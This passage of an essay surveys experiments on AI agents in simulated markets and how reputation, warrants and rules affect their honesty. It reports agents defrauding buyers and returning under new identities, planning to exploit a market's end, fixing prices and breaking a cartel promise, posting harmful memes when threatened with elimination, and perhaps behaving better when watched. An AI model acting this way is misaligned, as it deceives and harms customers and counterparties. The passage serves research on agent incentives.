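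*CoopEval* (2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among language models and found that reputation was much less effective than repeated play with the same partner. The models even cooperated slightly less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history, so a cheat had a reason to erase its record. Contracts worked better, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to get every agent to cooperate.

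### Starting again under a new name

A person who cheats may have to move to another town to escape a bad reputation, but an AI agent may need only a new account. Suppose a dishonest seller makes 5 per deal until somebody exposes it, which happens with probability q each time. It then returns under a new name. If buyers refuse to deal with any new name for its first m rounds, the seller makes 1 in each of those rounds. In the long run, it does no better than an honest seller, who makes 3 per round, if

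m ≥ 1/q.

One round of probation is enough if buyers always spot a fraud, but it takes ten if they spot one fraud in ten. A fee of 2/q for each new name, where q is the chance that buyers spot a fraud, would have the same effect. Either measure also burdens honest newcomers, who lose 2 in every round of probation.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with no probation for new sellers. Twelve sellers offered cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and one dishonest agent controlled up to nine of the sellers. It advertised poor cars as good ones. When an identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the agent replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

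Even so, the honest sellers won most of the business. The dishonest agent took less than 5 per cent of revenue with three false identities. With nine, it took 10 to 17 per cent, depending on which model the buyers used. Buyers also became more cautious, and bids fell from about ten to six per round.

If revenue was roughly proportional to bids, each honest seller's sales rose from about one per round to 1.7. The false identities had replaced some honest sellers, so the rest had fewer serious rivals.

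In a real market, somebody could add false sellers without removing any honest ones. Suppose there are three honest sellers and each buyer sees five listings at random. With nine false sellers, a buyer has an 84 per cent chance of seeing at least one honest listing. With 97 false sellers, the chance falls to 14 per cent. An honest seller with a perfect reputation can therefore still lose because hardly any buyers see its listing.

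Karten and colleagues also told some buyers to check each car's description against its price and the seller's reputation. When the dishonest agent had six false identities, these checks cut its share of revenue by roughly 30 per cent. Ordinary buyers had the same information but hadn't used it systematically.

### Putting money behind a claim

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, in which GPT-4o ran both buyers and sellers. A seller made $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by passing off a poor product as a good one, which cost the buyer $4. At first, only buyers' ratings discouraged fraud. When the researchers asked the sellers for their plans, all of them planned to exploit the end of the market, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and about 63 per cent planned to come back under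 a new identity.

In another version, sellers could attach a warrant to a claim by depositing $8. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and a seller who had lied then forfeited the deposit. If a share c of cheated buyers challenge, lying under a warrant earns 6 − 8c dollars on average, so honesty earns more once c exceeds one quarter.

A seller risks losing the deposit only when making a false claim. A warrant is therefore the kind of signal that Frank's theory of conscience needs, one that a cheat has to pay for again with each new partner. The warrant also makes honesty profitable for a seller with no scruples.

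With warrants, fraudulent sales fell from about 13 to 3 per cent of all sales, sellers' profits rose by almost a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. The experiment shows, as do other cases of enforcement against everyone, that honest conduct need not put a seller at a disadvantage. It does not show that a constrained seller beats an unconstrained one, because no seller had a moral rule that the others lacked.

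The sellers' reasoning changed too. They wrote mostly about repairing their reputations under ratings alone, and more about product quality and truthful marketing with warrants. Lei and colleagues conclude that enforcement changed how the agents thought as well as what they did. A simpler explanation is that sellers who cheat less have fewer bad ratings to worry about.

Warrants worked less well when messages among the sellers described a price war. Fraudulent sales averaged 8.0 per run with warrants and 9.8 without. The platform set all prices, so these messages did not reduce anyone's profit margin. Talk of competition alone may have made the sellers less honest, though with only five runs of each version, the result could easily be due to chance.

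### Rival shopkeepers

The emails that Li and colleagues studied came from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. Typically, four agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day and tries to maximise its own profit. The agents can email, trade with and pay each other, and their instructions don't tell them to behave well or badly.

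About 65 per cent of the flagged emails contained false statements of fact, but many may have been mistakes. The agents' reasoning was available for 218 of the flagged emails and confirmed bad intent in only 15 per cent of them. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted bank records that the agent could have checked. A rule against lying would not stop an agent from claiming to have paid when it wrongly believes it has, but a rule to check before making a claim might.

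An agent's next email to a rival was more likely to be misaligned if that rival had recently sent it a misaligned email. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 15.5 per cent. Honest agents therefore seem to have received slightly better treatment, though the link may not be causal.

Misconduct also became less common during the year, as Morrow found in wars, although backward induction predicts more cheating near a known end.

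In July 2026, three models competing in an Arena round were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If every customer buys the cheapest drink, that cut nearly triples Sol's profit until the others respond, because Sol makes 64 cents on every sale instead of 65 cents on a third of them.

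The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. One round can't show how much of this came from the broken promise. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but pseudonyms hid which models they were, so they could not have used Sol's record elsewhere as a warning.

An agent that refused to fix prices would have stayed out of the agreement, but one that only refused to break promises would have joined, kept its price at $2.15 and lost customers to Sol. By keeping its promise, it would also have helped maintain an agreement that cheated the customers.

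Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a better-behaved model that earned less. Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of the deception that Andon Labs had found in them, but it also performed worse, both alone and in the Arena. Its better conduct may not explain all of the difference, because it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a spatial reasoning test where deceiving others would not have helped.

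Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ this much about one time in ten.

Training the same model in two ways allows a cleaner comparison. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one version of GPT-4o to be purely self-interested and another to resemble Alger and Weibull's moralist. When two sellers set prices repeatedly under instructions that encouraged collusion, the moral agent charged the least and the untrained model charged nearly the monopoly price. When the instructions stressed competition, the moral agent charged much less than self-interested sellers would.

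Customers benefited from those low prices, but the sellers gave up profit, so the moral training looks like a handicap when both sellers have it. The result is odd, because a seller who asks what would happen if its rival acted the same way should favour high prices. The model may have learned a more ordinary idea of fairness than the one in the formula.

Agent Bazaar also tested whether it helps if some firms refuse to compete destructively. Five firms sold the same product, and the number instructed never to price below cost varied. When each customer compared three firms, 87 per cent of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt if none had this instruction, more than 80 per cent if three had it, and 7 per cent if all five did. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided bankruptcy without the instruction. When customers compared all five firms, most firms failed whichever model ran them, even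 if all had the instruction.

### The threat of elimination

A firm that expects to go bankrupt has little reason to protect its future reputation. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested how a similar threat, removal from a simulation, affects AI agents. Ten models chose memes about real news events and posted them to online communities, earning points called karma. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those with slurs or false claims about public figures. In the high-pressure version, an agent had to reach 50,000 karma or leave the simulation.

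Every model chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. In a further experiment with three of the models, adding the elimination rule raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 per cent, even when the rule was worded calmly. Neither asking for as much karma as possible nor setting a higher target without the threat of elimination raised the rate.

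When all ten models competed in a tournament, the less harmful ones tended to finish higher. The top three chose harmful memes between 21 and 24 per cent of the time, while the bottom two did so about 90 per cent of the time. But the designers had set payoffs that made harmful posts a bad bet. A post with popularity b earned up to 6b, but harmful posts had a 30 per cent chance of removal, which cost 4b. The average return on a harmful post was therefore

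0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b,

half of what an equally popular harmless post would earn. The next table gives average karma for the best available posts. Its last column doubles the popularity of harmful ones.

| Chance of removal | Best harmless post | Best harmful post | Best harmful post if twice as popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,425 | 4,756 | 9,512 |
| 30% | 5,425 | 2,854 | 5,708 |
| 50% | 5,425 | 951 | 1,902 |

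At the 30 per cent rate, doubling the popularity of harmful posts would have made them slightly more profitable than harmless ones, and the tournament might then have rewarded the worst-behaved agents.

With the actual payoffs, a rule against harmful posts would have raised the scores of nine of the ten agents. Gemma3-27B, which finished last, would have gained about 25,000 karma, enough to come fourth if the other scores had stayed the same. Under the accounting rule, its option loss would have been negative. The ban on harmful posts would have helped the agent even if no one trusted it more as a result, just as a rule against bluffing can help a gambler who bluffs too often.

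The agents did not learn much from having memes removed. They chose harmful memes 63.3 per cent of the time after a removal and 34.5 per cent after a round without one. Part of this gap would appear even if no agent reacted to removals, because the agents that post harmful memes most often also tend to have the most memes removed. But raising the announced removal rate to 50 per cent did not reduce harmful choices either.

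The penalty in TruthMarketTwin was much more effective, possibly because sellers could work out what a failed warrant would cost them, while the meme agents had to guess how popular a harmful post would be.

### From simulated markets to real ones

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that no existing system has a large, lasting population of agents with real autonomy that pursue their own objectives under shared rules. The economic simulations usually give agents separate objectives but include few agents, so they can't show whether a cheat among millions would run out of victims, or whether news of its cheating would spread fast enough to stop it.

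Small changes in wording may also affect the results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends testing for this. It describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs stayed fixed and only the agents' personas, the wording of the game or the format of their memory changed. Without such a test, researchers can't tell whether agents cooperated because of the payoffs or because of the wording.

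Models change quickly. GPT-4o was already old when Lei and colleagues published their results, and a newer model might find ways around the warrants or learn sooner that honesty is to its advantage. A model that recognises a simulation may also behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it can't hurt anyone real.

These experiments also leave out the people who choose the agents. In a real market, a user might drop an honest agent that earns less, as in Ao and Wu's model, or pay more for one that won't get him sued. A direct test would give similar users the same agent, some with a rule against deception and some without, and compare their earnings over many real deals. The comparison would have to include refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, since these may come long after the sale.
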